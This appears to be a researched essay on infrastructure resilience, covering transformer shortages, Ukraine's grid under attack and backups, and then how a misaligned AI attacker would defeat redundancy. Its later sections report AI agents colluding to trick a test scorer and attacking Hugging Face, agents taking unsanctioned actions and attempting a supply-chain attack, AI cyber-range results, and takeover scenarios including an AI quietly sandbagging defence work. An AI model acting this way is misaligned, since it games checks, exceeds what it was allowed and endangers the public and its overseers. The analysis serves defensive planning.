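Waits for new transformers have become much longer. In 2010, a high-voltage transformer took 5 to 12 months from a US manufacturer and 6 to 16 months from a foreign one, according to the Congressional Research Service. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Power Magazine reports that the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid.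 By May 2026, high-capacity units could take as long as four years, according to analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026). Waits have grown because raw materials are scarce and demand is rising. Demand for substation transformers rose 116% between 2019 and 2025 without any war damage in the United States, and an attack would add more orders to the backlog.

An operator can reduce the shortage as much by halving successful attacks as by halving repair time. By the same formula, an attacker can double the shortage without more strikes by choosing targets that take twice as long to repair.

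### Ukraine's power system since 2022

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system are the longest real test of repair under repeated attack. Russia knew the grid in detail because Ukraine had inherited it from the Soviet Union. Ukraine began with a large surplus of generating capacity. The International Energy Agency's *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025) estimates that operators had about 38 GW they could turn on when needed before 2022. Peak demand in the winter of 2023/24 was 18 GW, although it was low partly because the war had closed factories.

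Ukraine lost 19 GW of generating capacity in the first year to occupation, destruction and damage. The remaining 19 GW exceeded peak demand of 18 GW, but the early attacks concentrated on high-voltage substations, and a spare power plant can't supply a city whose substation is gone. Attacks in the spring of 2024 reduced the available capacity to 12 GW. Crews restored 3 GW before the next winter and continued repairs through 2025, and the energy ministry expected 17.6 GW to be ready for the winter of 2025/26.

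Russia then attacked again, and by late January 2026 its strikes had damaged about 8.5 GW of capacity since October, according to a minister cited in DiXi Group's *Russian War Against Ukraine* (2026), a weekly review by a Ukrainian think tank. Green Deal Ukraina (2026), an energy research project, counted about 1.4 GW returned to operation between December and January. Starting from 17.6 GW, that would leave about 10.5 GW. The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* gives roughly 11 GW for mid-January, against demand of 18 GW. These sources count capacity in slightly different ways, but their figures show that Russia damaged capacity faster than Ukraine repaired it.

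*Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) describes how Russia at first favoured disruption over destruction, apparently to keep the power system easy to restore after an occupation. From the winter of 2023/24, Russia also struck turbines and boilers in power plants. These take longer to repair than the transmission grid, which crews could often fix within hours or days, so each successful strike kept more capacity out of service. In the winter of 2025/26, Russia concentrated on large cities and their heating plants.

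Repair also gives the attacker new targets. Russia destroyed the Trypilska power plant in the spring of 2024. After crews rebuilt it, 19 drones severely damaged it again in September 2025. Russia also strikes some sites twice in quick succession, which endangers repair crews. More than 300 Ukrainian energy workers have died since 2022, according to Stubbe and colleagues. Transformers can come from abroad, but experienced crews are harder to replace. The formula for repair time assumes that crews are always available.

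### Spares from other countries

Donated equipment helped when it fitted Ukraine's grid. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that crews could install at once, because both countries had built their grids to the same Soviet voltages. Lithuania no longer needed them after preparing to join the continental European grid. Many other donated transformers, switches and relays needed extra engineering first. *Ukraine's Energy Sector in 2025* (2026), from the Ministry of Energy, reports more than 410 shipments that year, weighing over 5,382 tonnes in total. The weight is a poor guide to how much of the equipment crews could use immediately.

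Russian attacks are destroying Soviet-era equipment, and replacements are running out worldwide. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) reports that paperwork and funding gaps also slow deliveries. It recommends that donors pay for transport, installation and adaptation as well as the equipment, and that stockpiles be kept both in Ukraine and in neighbouring countries so that an attacker cannot target all of them. A spare stored abroad is less exposed than one beside the working transformer, but it takes longer to deliver because a very heavy machine has to be moved across a border.

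Standard designs would speed up repair, because one spare would fit many sites. Austria's grid operator has reduced its large transformers to four standard models. Standardizing conflicts with the case for diversity, since identical equipment can share a flaw. This matters less for transformers than for the computers that control them, because a missile destroys a transformer of any design.

### Concrete, air defence and small plants

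Ukraine protects its equipment at three levels. The first uses sandbags, nets and wire cages filled with stone, and the second adds reinforced concrete and electronic defences against drones. In tests, both reduced the damage from indirect hits by about half. The third level puts equipment underground or in shelters that can survive a direct missile strike, but Ukraine has built few of these. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that an underground substation costs roughly three times as much as an ordinary one. The operator could build three ordinary substations instead, but that would be the better choice only if the attacker lacked the weapons to destroy all three.

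The IEA considers air defence the best protection. According to DiXi Group, air defences destroyed 93% of the 714 drones and 55 missiles Russia used in two large attacks in January 2026. That left about 54, enough to cause significant damage. The size of the attacks matters as much as the interception rate. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reports analysts' estimates that mass strikes used about 2,800 missiles and drones from 2022 to 2024, and 12,800 in 2025 and early 2026. If the number of weapons quadruples, the share that gets through must fall to a quarter of what it was to keep the damage the same.

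Ukraine has also spread its generation over many small plants. According to the IEA, attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of the country's centralised generating capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity. Small plants are harder to find, especially new ones that don't appear on old maps, and crews can replace a broken solar panel while the rest keep working. But the comparison probably overstates how well small plants withstand attack, because Russia may have spared many of them when a large plant was a better use of a missile. Small plants can also be lost to occupation. Green Deal Ukraina reports that occupation and destruction reduced renewable capacity, which includes large wind and solar farms, from 9.6 GW to 7.4 GW between January 2022 and October 2025.

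Some of the clearest benefits were local. On 14 January 2026, the water utility in Mykolaiv kept its pumps running through a 12-hour power cut with batteries charged from the grid and solar panels. In Kyiv, the western bank coped better with the loss of large heating plants because it had small boiler houses. Troieshchyna, a district of 260,000 people on the eastern bank, depends on one high-voltage substation and one heat and power plant, so spare capacity elsewhere in Ukraine is of little use to it if either fails.

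In 2022, Ukraine kept its fuel reserves in a few large terminals, and attacks on these and on refineries quickly caused severe shortages. By the spring of 2026, suppliers were bringing petrol and diesel from so many places that Russian attacks could not disrupt deliveries, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW.

### Hours without electricity

Nobody seems to have published comparable outage totals for each winter. The best-known figure, 1,951 hours, comes from DiXi Group's *Electricity outages lasted 2 thousand hours for Ukrainian households in 2024*. It counts the hours when scheduled cuts were in force in most regions. The IEA quotes it as the hours that households went without power in 2025, which changes both the year and the meaning. From June 2024, the grid operator divided customers into six groups and cut off an average of two at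 a time. A typical household therefore lost power for perhaps a third of the 1,951 hours, about 650 hours, not counting emergency cuts.

| Winter | Cuts to household supply |
|---|---|
| 2022/23 | In force from the second half of October to mid-February, mostly round the clock |
| 2023/24 | No nationwide schedules from January until 16 May 2024 |
| 2024/25 | None in October and early November; in force for 36% of the hours in December |
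| 2025/26 | 17 hours a day or more in some areas in January, including Kyiv; almost 12 hours a day on average across the regions surveyed on 8 February; under 2 hours by early March |

The first three rows show when cuts were in force somewhere in most regions, while the last shows how long customers were without power. According to the United Nations' *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation*, people at times had electricity for only a couple of hours a day in the winter of 2025/26, and hundreds of thousands lost heating as temperatures fell below −20°C.

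The worst month of 2024 was July, when power cuts were in force 78% of the time. Hot weather had raised demand, and some power plants were out for scheduled maintenance. After the spring attacks, the system no longer had enough spare capacity to cover ordinary maintenance. An attacker can therefore cause outages months later without striking again, if the damage still hasn't been repaired.

Redundancy helped prevent a complete collapse. Ukraine avoided a system-wide blackout in the winter of 2025/26, and crews could reroute power while they repaired the grid. Air defence and lower demand also contributed, as did the country's nuclear plants, which provide 7.7 GW and which Russia cannot attack in the way it attacks other plants. It is therefore unclear how much of the survival was due to spare capacity alone. But the losses count against the idea that a large surplus is enough, because within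 four years Ukraine lost more than twice the capacity it needed for its winter peak, counting losses both before and after repairs.

Connections to the European grid gave Ukraine spare capacity abroad, but it used that capacity poorly at first. Imports averaged 775 MW until 17 January 2026, when Ukraine raised its limit on electricity prices, and then rose to more than 1,700 MW. Part of the backup had been available earlier, but only at prices above the old limit. Even after the change, damaged and overloaded lines inside Ukraine limited how much imported power could reach the east.

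### Backups that intruders can delete

Data are much easier to replace than transformers. A copy costs little, and an organisation that loses its original files can restore them from a copy in hours or days. An intruder who wants to cause lasting damage therefore has a reason to destroy the backups first, which is why ransomware attackers often look for them before revealing themselves.

A backup server protects well against a broken disk. But if it accepts the same administrator password as the main servers, an intruder who has that password can erase both. A backup that immediately mirrors every change is even worse, because it copies the deletion.

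An intruder on the network can't reach an offline backup, such as a disk in a cupboard, so somebody would have to go to the cupboard to destroy it. Restoring from the disk loses any changes made since the last copy. If the organisation copies its data once a week, it loses up to a week's changes, or half a week's on average. The disk is also exposed while staff connect it to make the next copy, and an intruder already in the network can wait for that moment. If staff alternate between two disks, at least one is always offline, though a patient intruder could damage each one when it is connected.

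Older copies help protect against intruders who wait before attacking. In the 2015 cyberattack on Ukrainian power companies, the intruders appear to have had access for more than six months. In such a case, an organisation that kept only its last four weekly copies would have none from before the break-in. The programs in those copies might contain the intruder's tools, so restoring them could let the intruder back in. Staff would have to reinstall the programs from clean originals, restore only the data, and change the stolen passwords. If restoring everything takes two weeks and the intruder can return every week, the organisation never gets its system back, however many good copies it keeps.

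## What changes when the attacker is a misaligned AI

The attackers in Ukraine, Poland and California were people with limited time and staff who had to break into equipment that others ran. A capable misaligned AI might face none of these limits. It could find flaws that all copies share with a fraction of the usual effort. It could run as thousands of instances (separate running copies of a model) that work together. It might already be operating the backups. If all of this is true, spares lose most of the protection they give against human attackers.

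Experiments and incidents from 2026 support parts of this argument, but other parts are conjecture. Nobody has publicly reported an AI disabling a power grid or a water supply for its own purposes.

### Cheaper searches for shared flaws

In the earlier cost model, an attacker pays 10 to disable a single pump directly, or 30 to find a flaw in a design and then 1 to disable each pump of that design. Suppose AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw from 30 to 3 and changes nothing else. Disabling five identical pumps then costs 3 + 5 = 8. Disabling five pumps of five different designs costs 5 × (3 + 1) = 20, because finding and using a flaw now costs less than disabling a pump directly, even if the flaw works on only one pump.

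| Five pumps | Finding a flaw costs 30 | Finding a flaw costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 35 | 8 |
| Five designs | 50 | 20 |
| One design, commands accepted only on site | 50 | 48 |

Diversity still more than doubles the attacker's cost, from 8 to 20. But an operator who bought five designs to make an attack cost 50 now gets less than half of that. A few designs also no longer work as well as many. With ten pumps, an attack used to cost 100 with either four or ten designs. Now it costs 22 with four designs and 40 with ten.

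The last row assumes that the controllers accept commands only from someone standing next to them, so using the flaw takes 9 units of effort per pump instead of 1. Stopping five identical pumps then takes almost as much effort as before. When flaws are easy to find, most of the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of using them.

Operators with unusual equipment lose the most. If 100 waterworks all buy the same five designs, the cheaper search lowers the attacker's cost of stopping each one only from 6.5 to about 5.2. A waterworks with a one-off controller used to be safe from such searches because finding a flaw cost 30 and saved the attacker only 9, but at a cost of 3 the search is worthwhile.

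The tenfold cut is an invented figure. The available tests measure how often AI models succeed at hacking tasks, which is only indirect evidence of what a usable flaw in a pump controller costs. Many of these tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, from the US company Anthropic, solved 73% of expert-level exercises in April 2026. In each exercise, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete any expert-level exercise before April 2025.

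AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure their limit. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and some of the human times are estimates.

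These results make it plausible that AI lowers the cost of finding vulnerabilities, and AISI adds that defenders have reported significant advances in finding them with recent models. But every target in such an exercise has a weakness, whereas someone examining a real controller doesn't know whether it has one and may pay for a long search that finds nothing.

### What the simulated networks leave out

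Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so AISI built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising break-ins, to test whole attacks. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and ends with the theft of data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

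In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, but failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the parts that involved ordinary office computers. A newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI had let the models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that they read and write, and expected them to do even better with more.

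The "three of ten" result is not the chance of losing a real plant. The test networks are small, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. Nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The machinery is simulated, so the tests can't show how a real pump would respond to harmful commands or whether staff could stop it by hand. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

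Other researchers have added defenders to their tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time in networks without defenders and 0 to 55% of the time in networks guarded by other AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. In most of the tests, a small model running on the defender's own computers protected the network as well as a leading model did, so a defender may not need the strongest model available.

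In these tests, every attacker that moved from one computer to another used login credentials. Attackers also used stolen and default passwords to get into the Ukrainian and Polish power companies. Giving each pump its own login and requiring a second proof of identity therefore makes the attack harder for both people and AI systems.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found further weaknesses in AI attackers. The attackers often missed less visible ways into a network, and their results varied from one run to the next. They also left warning signs and fell for honeypots, which are decoy computers that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. Decoys therefore work against AI attackers, at least for now, but like the dummy pumps, they are useless against an attacker that recognises them.

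### Many instances acting together

Attacker-defender models usually limit an attack by the number of people it takes. The 2004 grid study limited the attacker to six people. An AI can add attackers by starting more instances of itself for the price of the computing time. A thousand instances could strike a thousand sites in the same minute, whereas grid planners treat even two losses within a minute as an extreme event.

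This assumes that the instances would cooperate. In July 2026 many did, though no one had arranged it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and many of these looked for a way to cheat and discovered that other agents were running at the same time. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mainly in an effort to trick the program that scored the test. On 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company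 that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One of them set up several lines of research and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

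This evidence is the most worrying so far for an operator who relies on keeping copies separate. The calculation for several AI guards or controllers assumes that one going wrong doesn't affect the rest. Here the agents found one another, and later arrivals received a goal and instructions from those already there.

But agents running similar models didn't all behave alike. Only a small minority of the agents launched joined the exchange, and those that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face were the vast majority of those active at the time, so the other 500 in the exchange didn't necessarily refuse.

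The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. The data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

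The agents were trying to get a passing score, a very different goal from disabling a city. They also shared a task and ran at the same company in the same week. We can only guess whether instances working for different owners on unrelated jobs would find one another and agree on a goal.

Agents have acted without permission elsewhere too. AISI found that in ten of the 122 runs of one of its own tests, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI has since examined why Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident. In separate simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack goes through a supplier to reach its customers, and one supplier often serves every copy in a redundant system.

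### When the same AI runs the backups

An AI that already runs the pumps does not have to break into their controllers, as an outside attacker would. If it also runs the backups, adding another pump does not protect against it. The AI is then a minimal cut set by itself in the diagram of the waterworks, and it could make the system fail with almost no effort.

How likely operators are to hand over that much depends on the task. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four ways to divide work between AI and people in critical infrastructure:

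- The AI acts alone. This suits tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds or stopping a cascade of failures, for which people are too slow.
- The AI acts under supervision, and a person can interrupt it. This suits routine running and predicting when parts need maintenance.
- The AI needs a person's approval before it acts. This suits restoring service after a failure.
- People set the goals and limits, and the AI works within them. This suits a crisis.

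They argue against full automation and don't measure how widely operators use it. But their first category includes preventing cascades, which is also the purpose of the N-1 criterion. Preventing them requires speed, which is a good reason to let software act alone, but if that software is a misaligned AI, nobody can step in before the damage spreads. They require safeguards around the AI, and the safety standards they cite allow for protective devices that contain no AI. A simple relay that disconnects an overloaded line would still work if the AI did not cooperate.

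A manual fallback, like the one Ukrainian technicians used in 2015, has the same advantage. A waterworks that lets an AI run its pumps can keep a hand-operated valve and staff who practise using it. One pump that staff can operate by hand may protect better against a misaligned AI than several that only the AI can start.

The problem also arises if AI systems guard the equipment. Suppose that a dangerous command needs the approval of two AI checkers, and that each has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the two chances are independent, both are misaligned with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If both checkers are instances of one misaligned model, the probability is 1 in 100. For two different models, the beta-factor formula can describe the cases in between:

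P(both misaligned) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 50%, the result is about 1 in 200, so buying the second checker from another company would only halve the risk. Nobody knows the real value of β. Different models often make the same mistakes on test questions, but this is weak evidence that they would share a goal. Developers use similar methods and data, which is a reason to expect some correlation. But two misaligned models could have different goals, and one might report the other.

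### Detection and the race to fix flaws

An AI that succeeds in three of ten attempts can try again. If failed attempts cost nothing and each has the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed with a probability of 97%. Detection changes this a great deal. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that the defender notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

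P(success) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p = 30%, this is 100% if nobody ever notices, 46% if the defender notices half of the failed attempts, and 32% if the defender notices 90% of them. The AISI ranges match the first case, because failed attempts on them have no consequences. With several thousand instances, shutting out one may not stop the others, so the defender also has to learn from the first attempt and warn other sites.

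The warning time can be very short. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which defenders would have had about 30 seconds between the first scan of the target and the first attempt to break in, though it cautions that this figure depends on its setup. Thirty seconds is too short for a person to read an alert and decide what to do, but long enough for software to disconnect a computer. In AISI's incident, staff contained the agents within about an hour of discovering them, but the agents had already been active for some time.

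Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first. AISI did this with its own research platform, as AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes. Whether equal access to such tools favours the defender depends on how quickly fixes reach the equipment. Suppose an attacker and a defender are looking for the same flaw. The attacker finds it at an average rate of a per day and the defender at a rate of r, and the defender then needs d days to install a fix. The chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the fix is in place is

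P(attacker in time) = 1 − r/(a + r) × e^(−a × d)

The table compares searches that take 100 days on average with searches that take 10. Both sides have the same tools. In the last row, the manufacturer searches for 30 days before selling the product, while the attacker has no copy, and any later fix takes 30 days.

| Situation | Both need 100 days | Both need 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in use, fix takes 30 days | 63% | 98% |
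| Equipment in use, fix takes 3 days | 51% | 63% |
| New product, searched before sale | 47% | 5% |

When both sides get better tools, the attacker benefits if the equipment is already in use and fixes are slow. For a new product, the defender benefits, because the manufacturer finds most flaws before anybody can exploit them. The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains how people can agree about what AI can do and still disagree about who benefits. Power companies and waterworks use many controllers for decades and can't easily stop a plant to update them, so the first row may describe their situation for a long time.

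### What an attacker cannot do through software

An attacker with a stolen login can open a circuit breaker, but crews can close it again within hours. Keeping a region without power for months generally requires destroying heavy equipment. By the earlier formula, if each repair takes six hours, one strike a day keeps an average of a quarter of a unit out of service. If each strike destroys a transformer that takes two years to replace, the average is 730 units.

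An AI could make up for short outages by launching many attacks. A thousand software attacks a day, each undone in six hours, would keep 250 units out at any time. Operators would probably soon disconnect the equipment from the network and run it by hand. Some software attacks also damage equipment, as in Poland, where crews had to repair or replace controllers.

An AI needs robots, weapons or people to destroy transformers. It might pay or deceive people, as a human attacker would. Today, this need is a real limit on an AI acting alone. The limit would weaken if AI systems came to control large numbers of robots or a country's armed forces, as most accounts of an AI takeover assume they do.

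An AI may also have its own reasons to keep the infrastructure intact, since it runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Unless it has its own power supply, a national blackout would shut it down too. This makes it less likely to aim for a total blackout, but it doesn't protect customers from selective cuts. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, mentions the possibility that AI systems disrupt infrastructure to get more power for themselves. An AI in charge of load shedding could cut off towns to keep data centres running, while the grid remained stable and met its technical standards.

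### Keeping people alive as well as the power on

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, illustrates how people can be in danger even while infrastructure keeps working. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the leading economies by 2030. For about three months it builds factories and solar panels around people. Then it releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill most of the survivors. The AI doesn't need a blackout to do any of this, and extra power lines would keep its own factories running.

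Redundancy can therefore keep services running without keeping people alive. People can also survive when a major service fails. The water utility in Mykolaiv kept its pumps working on batteries and solar panels while the grid was down, and a town with wells and stored food could survive a long national blackout. But a population can have water and electricity and still be unable to do anything about the AI that supplies them. A third aim is therefore to keep people able to respond, which requires communication, trusted information and control over some equipment.

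Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

His main example is disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. If each case would otherwise infect 15 others, roughly as with measles, it would then infect 15/18, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

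Multiplying the factors is reasonable for a natural disease, but an adaptive attacker would look for a way around one of the barriers. If the warnings failed, the remaining factors would multiply to only 4 × 1.5 = 6, so each case would infect 2.5 others and the disease would spread. Buterin anticipates part of this objection by calling for sensors that can detect unknown viruses as well as familiar ones. Both his factors and the assumption that the attacker could defeat one of them are guesses.

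Buterin doesn't claim that such defences would win a war. He thinks they could deter one, because an AI that already has a powerful position would be risking it. In a simple model, an attack is worthwhile only if

chance of success > (value of waiting − value of failing) / (value of winning − value of failing)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. An AI that values waiting at 80 would attack only if its chance of success were above 80%, so even imperfect defences might deter it. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, and so values waiting at only 10, would attack at any chance above 10%. Deterrence also does nothing about an AI that waits because its chance of success improves every month.

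### Who would build the defences

Buterin sets three conditions for success. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control them all. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It also must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He is asking for defences without a common-mode weakness, in the sense used for pumps. He warns, for example, that governments could get lazy and all depend on the US software company Palantir.

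He is optimistic about the second condition. He concedes that an attacker with the only good bug-finding AI would find many flaws in the short term, but he thinks that once everybody has such tools, developers will find the flaws before release. This is the case in the last row of the table on fixing flaws, and his prediction holds only if operators replace their old equipment in time.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, that longer timelines would leave more time to prepare, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario. He also agrees that the three conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, but denies that they would prevent the AI from winning in the end. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and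 drones built by the world's largest economies.

His other objection is that misaligned AIs might be the ones building the filters, sensors and secure software. He imagines that the leading companies merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, though this isn't explicit in the scenario's darker ending. The only AI systems able to develop good defences would then be the misaligned ones. They could put a lot of visible effort into defence projects while skipping the ones that would work.

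Tom Davidson, in a reply to Kokotajlo, suggested that the company test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that staff could agree on what a missed idea meant, since people outside a company today can rarely agree on whether it neglects safety. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that a company united behind the request would have much more influence over its AI than a few critics have over a company. Kokotajlo conceded this, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI. So the disagreement is partly about how suspicious those leaders would be.

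They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders can safely be. Kokotajlo fears that well-behaved AI systems would lose if they were six months behind the misaligned one. Davidson thinks six months would matter little, because building factories and armies takes years. For comparison, AISI found that the best models anyone can download trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

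If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a leader 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its follower can. If AI research sped up until that length doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader's tasks 16 to 128 times as long. Buterin draws the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, but if growth accelerates, a small lead becomes a large one. In the worst case, whoever makes a sudden breakthrough uses it to make all the later ones first. AISI's figures describe the present gap and can't show which kind of growth will follow.

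Having several AI systems instead of one may not help if they are all misaligned. Finnveden expects that they might overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people, since people could offer them a share of future resources and have courts to make the promise credible. Finnveden favours making such offers but doubts that people would offer enough. Nobody has evidence from AI systems capable of overthrowing humanity. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face show that instances can cooperate, but they had nearly the same goal and nobody offered them anything to stop.

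Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic than Kokotajlo. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would find a way to win, even though nobody can predict how. On this view, preparing for a list of possible attacks would fail because the AI would use one that is not on the list. Grid planners have the same difficulty with losses they never modelled. Protective technology also has to be built in time to help. Yudkowsky, who joined the discussion of Buterin's reply without having read it, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging them.

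The argument that a misaligned AI could defeat redundancy through superior intelligence depends on how much more intelligent it is than the defenders. A chess master reliably beats a beginner in an even game, but can lose if the beginner starts with enough extra pieces. Redundancy, manual controls and physical barriers give defenders a similar advantage. Both sides of the debate can only guess whether that advantage could ever be enough against a vastly superior opponent, and no experiment with present models can settle the question.

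### Resilience to smaller disasters

Most harm from AI systems so far has been much smaller, and the case for resilience is easier to make for harm on that scale. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents a framework that Bernardi and colleagues developed for adapting society to AI. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread, because AI gets cheaper to develop and people can remove the safeguards. Society can then act at three points. With fraudulent emails written by AI, for example, avoidance means deterring people from sending them, defence means filtering them out, and remedy means compensating the victims.

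Spare pumps belong under defence because they keep an attack from cutting off the water, and stored transformers belong under remedy. The framework is convincing for harms that leave institutions working, but its remedies depend on there being someone left to compensate and someone left to pay. It also barely covers an attacker that helps design the defences.

Jackson also concentrates on accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that failures are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and leave little time to react. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents frequent. Each might cost millions to billions of dollars, well below a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel out much of what a country gains from AI.

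Jackson concludes that resilience can be a competitive advantage. Suppose country A adopts AI quickly and gains 100 a year, but loses 40 to accidents. Country B adopts it more slowly and gains 80, but has better backups and loses only 10. B's net gain is then 70 a year, compared with 60 for A. Citing Yudkowsky and Soares, Jackson treats human extinction as one extreme of a range of outcomes, and he makes his case for the outcomes between the extremes.

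Krueger (2026) objects to that order of priorities in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that all other resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This doesn't contradict Jackson's calculation, which applies only if people survive. A waterworks can reasonably buy a hand-operated pump without deciding who is right, because the pump also helps after a faulty update or an ordinary break-in. A government dividing money between spare transformers and preventing dangerous AI can't avoid the question so easily.
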